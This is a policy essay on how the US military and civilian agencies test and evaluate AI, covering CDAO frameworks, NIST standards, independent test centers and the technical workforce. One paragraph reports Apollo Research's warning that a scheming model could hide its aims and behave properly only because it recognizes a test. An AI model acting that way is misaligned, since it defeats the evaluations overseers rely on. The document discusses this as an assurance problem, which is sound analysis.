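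CDAO started with computer vision. Bennet (2022) reported that its first call for prototypes, in November 2022, asked for tools to test object detection and image classification. The report listed language processing, systems integration, the evaluation of humans with machines, and performance monitoring as outside that scope, though the program was also meant to address them. Computer vision was a sensible place to begin because image classifiers were in use and their errors are fairly easy to count, but this left the harder parts of the commission's program for later. In the August slides, CDAO presented testing after deployment as a new addition to its work and asked basic questions about it, including what instruments a fielded system should carry and what people should do when the readings look bad.

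By February 2024 the office had four frameworks for planning tests, set out in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The table applies each to the launcher-finding software.

| CDAO framework | What testers evaluate | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data | Share of launchers found in a set of labeled images |
| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system | Whether alarms still arrive when the radio link is poor |
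| Human systems integration | Whether it helps people understand a situation, decide and act | Whether an analyst with the software finds more launchers than one without it |
| Operational | Whether it can perform a realistic mission against a realistic enemy | Whether a crew finds launchers hidden under nets |

The frameworks cover much of what Horvitz and colleagues had recommended, and they prevent a program from treating a good score on labeled images as the end of testing. But they are advice. CDAO's website, *Testing and Evaluation*, presents each one under a heading that begins "What to Consider," beside a list of questions that programs answer for themselves, such as whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability.

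The ranges needed more work than the tools. In 2021 the National Academies reported that many of the military's test ranges dated from the Second World War and that new technology was developing faster than the ranges could adapt. A follow-up report, *Enabling DoD's Test Ranges and Infrastructure to Meet Threats and Operational Needs* (2022), called on the department to formalize a live, virtual and constructive range capability for operational tests that involve several services. The commission had recommended much the same a year earlier, with AI in mind. Ranges are expensive and serve every kind of weapon, so AI tests have to compete for them with tests of missiles and aircraft.

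In 2022 CDAO and AFWERX, an Air Force innovation office, set up a proving ground for autonomy, data and AI at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its staff judge whether a commercial technology suits the Air Force and then design a test plan for it. The National Academies committee called the proving ground an encouraging first step.

The Department of Defense (2025) issued a detailed guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. It advised programs to bring in test teams at the start of development, because each refinement of a model needs evaluation. It also recommended formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that software has a given property. Engineers cannot prove that a classifier will recognize every launcher, but they may be able to prove that the conventional code around it never passes a target to a weapon without a signal from the operator, whatever the classifier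 outputs. Such a proof covers every case, which test flights cannot do, but it does not show that the operator will make a good decision.

In September the Department of Defense (2025) published a second guidebook, on testing autonomous systems, which operate without continuous human control. When a pilot flies a drone remotely, testers can rely on the pilot's training for much of the drone's behavior. An autonomous drone has to observe, interpret and decide for itself, so the department told test teams to treat the absence of an operator as a key challenge. The guidebook also covers live, virtual and constructive testing. By late 2025 the Pentagon had a written framework for most of what the commission had requested.

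### Why reviewers were still dissatisfied

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from the Air Force, whose leaders asked the National Academies to study how to test AI under operational conditions. The study committee held sessions to gather information and examined projects, above all Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied machine learning to drone video. It reported that it had trouble assessing the Air Force's methods for testing AI because the testing was so ad hoc and formal guidance so scarce.

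The National Academies found that the Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through its standard process for major programs. Its AI projects were research efforts, demonstrations, or upgrades and prototypes added to existing systems. Most of the projects that the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice in their testing, but each had improvised its own methods, and improvised methods are inconsistent and hard to extend to hundreds of systems. Testing had also concentrated on algorithms for images and language and had not fully extended to whole systems. The Air Force had no standard process for measuring how well people and software worked together, although its testers were especially good at assessing how pilots interact with aircraft.

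The committee partly corrected the commission's account of attacks on AI. Much of the research on fooling AI assumes that the attacker has free access to the model, which is unlikely with a protected military system. Researchers designed the published defenses against known attacks and tested them on benchmark images that don't resemble operations. Making a model more robust also seemed to make it less accurate. A red team that follows the literature could therefore spend its time on attacks that no enemy can carry out and miss new attacks. The committee recommended research into the trade-off between robustness and performance, and a dedicated red team whose findings would guide tests and spending.

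The committee's overall judgment was that the Air Force would be unable to incorporate AI successfully without much better testing. But it credited a testing network that JAIC had set up with increasing the available resources over the previous two years.

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the secretary of defense, also favored continuous testing after a separate study that Congress had requested in the defense act for fiscal 2022. A task force held eleven meetings on testing across the department. It examined AI together with hypersonic weapons and directed energy, such as lasers, and concluded that test methods have to mature alongside each technology. The board wanted the Pentagon to stop treating testing mainly as a step in buying a system, partly because the military learns much of what it knows about a system's performance after formal testing ends, in training and operations.

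This supports the commission's recommendation, but it also suggests that machine learning was only part of the problem. The board found similar problems in testing conventional software and missions that combine systems from several services. Fixing those problems would have left the department with less to do for AI.

Later reviewers raised related complaints. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Josh Wallin called for testing that could keep pace with the technology (CNAS 2025). His recommendations included early dialogue between program offices, testers and operators, and broader safety policies for the tests themselves. The Pentagon had worked with the company Scale AI to evaluate models, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged it to move beyond ad hoc or vendor-led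 evaluations. The paper proposed tests led by the department, benchmarks that continue after purchase, and measures for teams of humans and AI. Measures for such teams had been a gap in the Air Force in 2023 and in the commission's earlier list of research.

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies. Defense organizations had called modern testing crucial to getting weapons to troops faster, but their policies did not support it well enough. The office made 13 recommendations, according to the news report *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The audit covered weapons in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

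Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, gave a similar assessment in 2025, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates, although he thought nobody in the world was better at testing than the American services. Both can be true, because a service that excels at testing aircraft may still have no settled way to retest a model after each update.

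### Who can say no

Good tests prevent little harm if a program can ignore them. The commission's main leadership proposal was for every department or agency critical to national security, and every branch of the armed services, to have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. In early 2021 only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead. Elsewhere, the commission found, employees typically took on the role part time and as volunteers.

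The new officials would run training, give expert advice, coordinate with other agencies and shape purchasing policy. They could make sure that a contract required a test report, but their listed duties do not include the power to reject a system because of its results. The commission also wanted a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk AI systems. Its summary of the chapter does not specify which systems would qualify, who would review them or whether a negative review would be binding. In its January draft, the commission proposed an AI adviser on the staff of every combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations. Much like a military lawyer, this officer would explain the limits of AI systems and point out inappropriate use, but the commander could overrule the advice.

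In its Air Force study, the National Academies found that nobody below the secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change testing rules across the department. An operations commander at Eglin had taken on a second job in 2022 as chief of AI test and operations, but did not have enough authority to make such changes. The committee recommended appointing a "champion," a general or senior civilian with the power and resources to make sure that programs planned and paid for AI testing from the start, but it did not propose giving the champion a veto over individual systems.

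The Pentagon did have a formal checkpoint for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It also calls for more testing when a change alters how the weapon operates. The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, it did so because of advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and it kept the core of the directive the same.

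The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets rules for autonomous weapons but, as War on the Rocks has pointed out, does not ban any type. The directive's defenders argue in that publication that people exercise judgment when they authorize force, and that many conventional munitions also lack constant human oversight in flight. A program must first determine whether the rules for senior review apply to it, and the directive includes a flow chart to help.

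Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, objected that designated officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, which would mean it had stopped none in its first seven years. The military may have developed nothing in that period that met the definition, or programs may have designed or classified their weapons to avoid review. The spokesperson's statement does not show which explanation is right, and it does not cover weapons developed since.

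NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the summary of the final report's fourth chapter, concluded that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. Chapter 7 of the report called for an entirely new type of testing. The two positions are consistent if the first is about who reviews a weapon and the second is about the evidence they review. But approving a weapon on weak evidence does not make it safe, so the commission should have made its confidence in the procedures conditional on the new testing.

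The directive also covers only part of military AI. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It probably does not cover a program that ranks possible targets for an analyst, even though the program's errors can be just as deadly if the analyst passes a target to a commander who orders an ordinary bomber to strike it.

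The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational testing and does not answer to the programs it examines, could fill some of these gaps. In 2023 the National Academies found that DOT&E had produced an initial roadmap for testing AI but no formal guidance for the whole department. The committee expected DOT&E to adapt CDAO's frameworks and issue them more widely, which would have given the advice more weight. By 2024 DOT&E had its own adviser on software and AI, who helped sponsor the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a study led by Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech.

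The Pentagon's leadership then shrank DOT&E with a 2025 directive that ended its contractor support, cut leadership positions and removed activities that the law did not require. The office kept its legal duties, chiefly confirming that designated major programs meet the requirements for operational and live-fire testing. The cuts may matter more for AI than for tanks or ships, because the Air Force's AI in 2023 consisted of demonstrations, upgrades and prototypes, and an office that concentrates on major programs will see few of those. The office also has less capacity to develop methods before a law requires them.

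AI assurance remained part of federal policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, framed as a race against China, contains about 19 recommendations that name the Defense Department, according to Breaking Defense. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) explains that one of them directs the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office, NIST, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, to refine the Pentagon's responsible AI frameworks and publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

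Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive behavior in AI, picked out two principles in the existing frameworks. Reliability means that a model dependably does its job without undesirable behavior. Governability means that people can disengage or deactivate a model that behaves in unintended ways. Apollo Research warned that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, may conflict with both principles, particularly when the model hides those aims, which is called scheming. A test can confirm that a launcher classifier shuts down when someone cuts the power. If a more capable model shuts down properly because it has recognized the test, the result is weaker evidence of what it will do in the field.

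### The cost of waiting

A serious argument for testing less is that delay can also harm civilians. NSCAI's January draft cited a study of the war in Afghanistan in which about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties resulted from misidentified targets. If software identifies targets better than tired people do, each month of testing delays a system that would prevent some of these casualties. The draft also argued that in combat it may sometimes be reasonable to use a system that offers an immediate advantage, while recognizing that it might fail.

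An invented calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose people using current methods pick the wrong target 10 times in 1,000. New software will reduce this to 5 if it works, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and will raise it to 40. If the military fields the software at once and nobody notices the fault, the expected rate is:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 errors per 1,000

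That is better than current methods, so the military should use the untested software if the only alternative were never to use it.

A three-month test that reliably exposed the fault would do better still. The error rate would stay at 10 per 1,000 during the test and then average 5.5, because the military would keep its old methods if the software turned out to be faulty. The average over the first year would be about 6.6. With a nine-month test it would be about 8.9, slightly worse than with no test. Over two years, however, even the nine-month test would lead to fewer errors, about 7.2 per 1,000 compared with 8.5.

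The answer changes again if users would notice the fault themselves within a month and go back to the old methods. Immediate use would then average about 5.8 errors per 1,000 in the first year, fewer than with any of the tests. The case for quick fielding is therefore strong for software whose mistakes users notice quickly, such as a program that orders spare parts. It is much weaker for software that selects targets, because investigators may take months to learn that a strike hit the wrong building, or may never learn it.

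Much of the delay also comes from the military leaving testing until the end. A team that brings in testers at the start and tests each version as engineers finish it does not need a separate nine-month test phase afterward. The Defense Science Board recommended this kind of continuous testing as a way to gain speed. A waiver also saves time, but it does not help commanders learn whether the 10 percent chance has come true.

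### Maven and the strike on Minab

Project Maven, the National Academies committee's main case study, later gave its name to a much larger system made by Palantir. According to press reports, this system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials list outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI as causes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so these explanations remain unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the software contributed.

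Having a person approve each target is a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to do it well. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, checking them all takes about 333 hours of work, or 14 people working around the clock. A large staff could do that, so the pace alone does not show that the checks were rushed.

The explanations in the press would require different tests. If the intelligence was out of date, a model could have processed it perfectly and still contributed to a terrible result, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem. A test of the whole system could check whether the screen shows the age of the latest image and whether a warning from one office reaches the person who approves the strike. If people relied too much on the software, only a test that includes them would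 reveal it.

Testers could run such a trial without firing a weapon. They might hide 40 outdated records among 1,000 simulated targets and give trained staff 20 minutes to approve or reject each target. They could then repeat the test with a fresh set and two minutes per target. If the staff caught 36 of the outdated records at the slower pace and 15 at the faster one, commanders would know before a war how much protection human approval provided at each pace.

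## Civilian measurement standards and independent test centers

Two of the commission's testing proposals extended beyond the Pentagon. NSCAI wanted NIST, the government's civilian measurement agency, to give all agencies common ways to measure AI. NIST has done part of this work, which overlapped with work Congress had already ordered. NSCAI also wanted independent centers to test national security systems that could affect Americans, but no such center appears to exist.

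### What NIST was to provide

The commission recommended that NIST supply and update standards, metrics and tools so that people could have "qualified confidence" in AI models and in their data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST would lead the work, with help from experts and users in industry, universities and government.

A metric is a defined quantity, such as the share of matches that are wrong. A tool is software that computes it, and a standard is a document that sets a common way to compute it. Suppose airport software compares travelers' faces with a watch list and gives each match a confidence level. Of 500 matches given a confidence of 50 percent, 350 (70 percent) are right. Of another 500 given a confidence of 95 percent, 375 (75 percent) are right.

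One agency compares the average confidence, 72.5 percent, with the overall share of correct matches, also 72.5 percent, and concludes that the confidence levels are accurate. A second agency checks the two groups separately and finds that the confidence level in each is off by 20 percentage points. Both agencies did the arithmetic correctly, but only the second agency's check shows that an officer shouldn't take a "95 percent" match at face value. Without an agreed method for checking confidence levels, a contractor can quote whichever figure looks better.

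NIST would have to refresh its tools because test data become less useful over time. Once test images are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident.

### What Congress had already ordered

NIST issued a plan for federal work on AI standards in August 2019, before the commission published its interim report. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The commission's 2020 proposals, some of which went into the same act, may have influenced that directive. The commission's final report, submitted two months after the act became law, endorsed a project already under way and cannot have prompted it.

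NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An agency with the airport software would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out whom its errors could harm (map), test how often those errors occur (measure), and then fix, restrict or drop the software if necessary (manage). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the framework is voluntary, and it has been helping other federal agencies apply it. The framework sets no pass marks, and users choose their own metrics.

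AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to a NIST report covered in GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. The commission's request for metrics therefore remained largely unmet. NIST suggested that standards writers use a "theory of change," an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, so that people can later check whether it did.

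### The draft standard on testing

In 2025 NIST began work on a document closer to what the commission had in mind. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a general TEVV standard. A "zero draft" is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with public comments and then hands to private-sector bodies that write voluntary standards.

The outline first clarifies terms. NIST treats evaluation as the general activity and testing as one of many methods, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Interviewing users is another method. Validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting. NIST also found that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with how other fields use the term.

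Independent testers start without knowledge of the model or the setting where it will be used, and they need information from both developers and users because neither group usually knows enough about both. According to NIST, a developer understands the model but may not know what resellers and users will do with it, while users know the setting but not the model.

NIST acknowledges that engineers generally cannot verify large models formally and that many findings will be probabilities. It expects that some disputed questions, including some about ethical behavior, may never be fully open to TEVV. Evaluators also have to turn broad goals into something they can measure, and they can do this badly. For instance, if an organization defines "security" as only the security of the model, its results will exclude the infrastructure around it. NIST therefore wants evaluation reports to explain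 what the evaluators could not measure, as well as how accurate and general their findings are.

NIST asked for comments by September 12, 2025, and planned to write a full draft for another round of comments. It would then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. If the subcommittee took up the project, NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor, and it did not expect to maintain the document. The commission had wanted NIST to keep its standards current, but under this plan an international committee would decide when to revise this one.

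International standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, so a finished standard is unlikely before 2028. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) still described identifying proven, scalable techniques and metrics as a goal for the agency's AI Consortium, five years after the commission asked for them.

### How a third-party center would work

The proposal for test centers came from the commission's chapter on civil liberties, which NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* summarizes. The chapter covered the use of AI by intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies. Mistakes by such systems can affect people who never agreed to use them, and can affect some groups more than others. The commissioners cited a 2019 NIST study of face recognition and the Gender Shades project, which had found several systems very accurate for white men but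 significantly less accurate for women and people of color.

The final report called for independent centers to test AI systems related to national security "that could impact U.S. persons" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection*, 2021). In intelligence law, a "U.S. person" is broadly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organization, so a system that affected only foreign visitors would probably fall outside the proposal.

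NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report, recommends that Congress establish the center or centers and give NIST $1.2 million a year for them starting in fiscal 2022. The commission called all the figures in the table initial estimates. Its January 2021 draft suggested that a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a national laboratory or a university-affiliated research center could do the testing. An FFRDC is a research organization, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that a university, nonprofit or other private body runs for the government under a long-term agreement. Under the draft, testing would be mandatory for high-stakes systems and voluntary for others.

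Agencies would have kept some responsibility. The law firm Wiley explained in *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021) that each agency covered would choose an office, committee or team to review AI before deployment, and would document every risk it accepted. The Department of Homeland Security's own reviewers would look at the airport software first. If it counted as high-stakes, the department would submit it to the center, whose staff would run their own tests and report the results.

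The table below compares the draft and the funding table with the decisions that such a process needs.

| Question | Settled there | Not settled there |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits a system? | Agencies, which must do so if it is high-stakes | What counts as high-stakes; an unnamed organization would set the criteria |
| Who tests it? | An independent center, with money going to NIST | Whether NIST would run tests or pay a laboratory to do so |
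| What access do testers get? | Nothing specific | Access to the model, its training data and records of its use |
| Who sees the result? | The agency, which gains outside expertise | Whether Congress, the courts or the public see it too |
| Does a failed test bind anyone? | Nothing specific | Whether an agency may use the system anyway |

How much a test center can learn about facial recognition software depends on its access. If testers can only submit photographs and read the results, they can measure error rates. If they also have the training data, they can check whether the developer trained the software on the test images. They also need to watch officers use the software, because officers may trust the matches too much.

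Independent test centers would also need many photographs. Suppose a center tests the software on photographs of 100,000 men and 100,000 women who are not on the watch list, and it wrongly matches 10 of the men and 20 of the women. The measured error rate is twice as high for women, but if the true rates were equal, chance would still split the 30 errors at least this unevenly about one time in ten. With a million people in each group and 100 and 200 errors, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Few organizations outside government hold that many suitable photographs of travelers, so a center would depend on the department for data as well as for the software.

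Who sees the test results matters to people whom the software flags by mistake. The January draft mentioned people denied a visa, placed on a no-fly list or arrested because of an error, and a test report could help them challenge the decision. The commission did propose other ways to inform the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it wanted Congress to require agencies including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to produce risk and impact assessments. These could have included test results, but the January draft did not require that.

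The duty to document accepted risks suggests that the agency would have kept the final decision. Mandatory testing would still have been useful, because an official who approved a system after a bad report would have had to explain why, but it would not have stopped an official who was willing to give that explanation. The commission could have required the head of the agency to approve any such exception in writing and notify Congress, which would have made results harder to ignore without giving the testers a veto.

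### Later proposals

In early 2022 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a more detailed design. The page is undated, but it cites an article from January 7, 2022, and describes a laboratory's AI testbed as due to launch in early 2022. The institute proposed a testbed at NIST where specialists would evaluate AI that the government buys to provide services to Americans, such as software that identifies people eligible for benefits.

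An agency would submit its model with information on the model's purpose, designers and data, and on the people it affects. Researchers from several fields would then choose tests to suit that model. They would need to know the setting in which it would be used. In the proposal's example, medical software that detected collapsed lungs very accurately at one clinical site did worse at a second, where the patients were different. After testing, the researchers would write a "report card" describing their methods and results, the ways the model might fail, and how the agency should monitor it.

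The proposal answered several of the questions about access and reporting, but for public services instead of national security. The report card would still have been advisory, with no power to block a system. The proposal cites the commission's 2019 interim report but not its final one, so it is weak evidence that the call for test centers had much influence.

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in the same act that ordered the risk framework. The committee's recommendation *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023) proposed a rapid response team at an existing federally funded research and development center, with the Commerce Department leading a group of sponsoring agencies. The team would catalog AI incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and help others develop test methods. It would handle open, restricted and classified work.

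The committee's model was the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA established at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1980s. The team had its first capabilities within months because the institute already existed, an argument that would also have favored the commission's test centers. But an emergency team helps companies and agencies deal with faults, and it has less reason to ask whether an agency should use a system on the public at all.

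Other proposals were closer to the commission's concern with rights. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, called for mandatory independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems. Its head, Alan Davidson, compared them to financial audits, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). In May, Laperruque (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Congress that AI the government uses for national security should undergo independent testing and meet high performance standards.

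The advisory committee's law enforcement subcommittee also approved recommendations for testing AI tools in the field and wanted agencies to make the results public, according to Biometric Update's *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent, standardized AI field testing*. Publishing them would address secrecy more directly than the commission had, but field tests by the police are not the same as an independent test center.

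The closest existing body is probably CAISI, the NIST center that evaluates AI companies' models. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But it mainly examines what a model can do, while the commission wanted somebody to examine how an agency's system could affect people. A model might do well on a capability test and still cause wrongful arrests when an agency connects it to outdated records.

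Recent proposals published by the Federation of American Scientists also suggest that the gap remains. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at the Commerce Department, on the grounds that no federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. A fellowship proposal in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would instead have the Pentagon designate existing FFRDCs as third-party assessors for frontier AI.

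### Cost, secrecy and missing metrics

The case for independent testers starts from a conflict of interest. The people who bought a system want it to work, and those who built it want to sell more. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator, while AI companies mostly test in private. Customers can at least complain about an ordinary product or buy something else, but a traveler stopped by mistake by airport software can't choose another border agency.

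The independence of testing depends on who pays for it as well as who does it. A laboratory that earns much of its income from the Department of Homeland Security has an incentive to evaluate the department's software leniently. Sending the money through NIST, as the commission proposed, would weaken that incentive.

A serious objection to the proposal as written is that $1.2 million a year would pay for few staff. In the same table, NSCAI asked for $3.3 million a year for 11 people to work on international AI standards, or $300,000 each including travel and administration. At that rate, the center could employ four people. If testing one system took two of them three months, the center could test eight systems a year, with no time to retest any after an update. The commission also asked for $25 million a year for AI testbeds at NIST, about 20 times the center's budget. The center might have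 been able to use that equipment, but it would still have needed people to run the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes assessments that check whether a developer's own tests were sound from assessments that use different methods to check its claims. A center with four staff could read an agency's test reports and repeat a few important measurements, but it could not independently test every high-stakes system used by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The low budget is therefore a better reason to spend more or test fewer systems than to have no center.

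The government can evidently arrange for outsiders to test sensitive systems while maintaining secrecy. FFRDCs and national laboratories already do classified work, and the advisory committee favored an FFRDC partly because companies could share proprietary information there. CAISI will test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

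Publishing the results is harder. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reported that the national cyber director had told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. If that is right, even a working test center can quickly lose its public role. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published list of faces that the airport software misses would help people evade it. But an agency could publish error rates for men and women without revealing how to fool the software. It could also give the full report to cleared members of Congress.

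The lack of agreed metrics is the strongest objection to giving a center a veto. If nobody has agreed how accurate a system must be, a failing grade is the testers' opinion, and a different laboratory might pass the same system. The objection is weaker against a center that reports facts, because testers can establish that software wrongly matches twice as many women as men even if people disagree about whether that difference is acceptable.

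Face recognition would have been a sensible place to start, because NIST had tested companies' algorithms for years and the main errors are easy to define. The software either matches two different people or fails to match two photographs of the same person. A program that summarizes intelligence reports is much harder to grade, because two good analysts may disagree about what a summary should include. A center could start by having analysts summarize the same reports and measuring how often they leave out something the others consider essential. Without that comparison, the center would not know whether a program that omits an important fact from one summary in ten does worse than analysts do.

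## Technical staff for government testing

Test centers, ranges and standards all need people who can use them, and the commission believed the government had far too few. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, the summary of the final report's sixth chapter, called the shortage at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025. It proposed a personnel corps, a part-time reserve, a federal university, new career fields and better tools. Most of these proposals would have produced general technologists rather than testers, and neither the corps, the reserve nor the university appears to exist in the form the commission described. In November 2026, CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government, had no permanent director and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

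### Slow hiring and poor tools

The commissioners listed low pay, a cumbersome hiring process and slow security clearances among the obstacles to recruiting technologists into government. But they thought the biggest was that technologists expected, often rightly, to find it hard to do meaningful work with modern tools there. NSCAI wrote in its January 2021 draft that even highly skilled technologists regularly lacked access to software engineering tools.

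Poor tools are a particular problem for testers. Someone checking a contractor's mine-hunting software needs software such as PyTorch, an open-source library for building and running neural networks, to load the model and try it on new images. If the agency doesn't allow PyTorch on its computers, the tester can do little more than read the contractor's own report.

The draft also reports, surprisingly, that the commission had been "unable to identify a gap in hiring authorities for the digital workforce." A hiring authority is a legal power to recruit people, and many let an agency skip parts of the standard process. NSCAI's summary of the final chapter omits this finding but describes the same problems. Hiring took too long, and agencies struggled to offer young experts, or experts without a degree, a pay grade that matched their skills.

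Other evidence supports the draft. At the U.S. Senate hearing recorded in *Senate Hearing 116-268*, a speaker complained that the government had many hiring authorities but seldom used most of them. The average federal hire took 98 days in 2018, and the speaker thought even the official 80-day target was too slow to compete with private companies. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that works for the Pentagon, found that Congress had already authorized higher pay caps for scientific and technical staff, special promotions for people with critical skills, and exchange programs. More legislation would do little good if personnel offices did not use the powers they already had.

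A simple calculation shows how slow hiring and short careers combine. If people stay in a post for *s* years on average and the post is then empty for *v* years, the share of posts empty at any time is:

*v* / (*s* + *v*)

In a hypothetical test office with 30 posts, where people stay for two years, three or four posts are empty on average if each replacement takes 98 days. If the replacement also has to wait 180 days for a security clearance before starting, about eight are empty. The office could reduce that to four by eliminating most of the wait for clearances, or by persuading people to stay for five years instead of two. Longer stays would also mean that fewer of the staff are beginners.

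The commission had weaker evidence for ranking tools above pay. It cited its staff's May 2019 discussions with the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service, two groups of technologists already working with the Pentagon. Those discussions were unlikely to include people who had turned down government work because of the salary.

### The Digital Corps

Departments and some agencies would each have set up a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps. The Army manages doctors separately because their skills do not fit its usual system of assignments and promotions. A Digital Corps would recruit and train software engineers and AI specialists, certify their skills, manage their careers and assign them to posts, while the agency guided their daily work. The commissioners wanted members to be able to spend a whole career in their own field.

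The commission proposed the corps to manage expertise, but the corps could also have protected testers. In an ordinary program office, if a statistician reports that the mine-hunting software misses too many mines, the manager who wants to get the software into service may also write the statistician's performance review. In a corps, a senior statistician from outside the program could write the review, and the corps could move the tester to another program if the tester's relationship with the manager broke down. This is probably the best of the commission's talent proposals for testing, although a corps made up entirely of programmers would have provided no testers.

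A few months before the commission's final report, the Day One Project (2020) published a different plan, also called a "Digital Corps." The project, a platform for science and technology policy ideas, proposed in December 2020 to give young technologists two-year fellowships in the federal government and hoped to recruit thousands a year. Fellowships bring in new people quickly but do not change how agencies promote or assign their permanent staff, and changing that was the main purpose of the commission's corps. Fellows would also leave at about the time they had learned how a weapons program works. An agency with a fellowship called a digital corps has therefore not necessarily adopted the commission's plan.

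### The National Reserve Digital Corps

The commission proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for the many technologists who did not want a government career but might work for the government part-time. It made the proposal in its July 2020 recommendations and again in its final report. Members would keep their outside careers and work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The number comes from the military reserves. AIwire (2020) reported that it consists of two or three days a month and a two-week stint; two days a month plus 14 days makes 38 a year.

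The plan included scholarships like those of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which pays for students' education in return for military service. Students would work as government interns for part of the summer and commit to five years in the reserve, moving between agencies from project to project. At the minimum of 38 days a year, a scholarship holder would owe the government 190 days in total, less than one year of full-time work.

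About six reservists would provide as many working days as one full-time employee, but those days would be scattered. A reservist who comes in twice a month could review the test plan for the sonar drone but could hardly supervise 299 trips. The two-week stint would suit red teaming better, because an attack on a system can be a short, intense project, and people who attack commercial systems for a living may know techniques that government staff do not. The commission did not list testing among the reservists' roles, and it acknowledged that part-time staff could not replace full-time employees.

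NSCAI's January draft proposed that reservists be civilian government employees, but the final version proposed making them Special Government Employees, a legal category for experts who work for the government temporarily or part time. These employees can keep outside jobs, which creates conflicts of interest in testing. An engineer from a company that sells image classifiers should not help decide whether the Navy accepts that company's classifier, or a competitor's. Agencies could assign reservists to projects unrelated to their outside jobs, but in a field with few large suppliers that may exclude the people who know most about the system.

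### The US Digital Service Academy

The commissioners did not think the government could solve its shortage by recruiting. They cited figures from the education group Code.org showing that in 2020 the United States had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs, while its universities produced 71,000 new computer scientists a year. They therefore proposed a US Digital Service Academy, an accredited university, modeled on the five military academies, to train civilians for every federal department.

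Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board, and would have to work for the government for at least five years after graduating, according to Times Higher Education's *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government*. The first cohort would have 500 undergraduates. Federal News Network reported that students would intern at agencies and technology companies and go through the security clearance process during the four-year degree. It also reported that they would get help finding a post in their final year and would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale.

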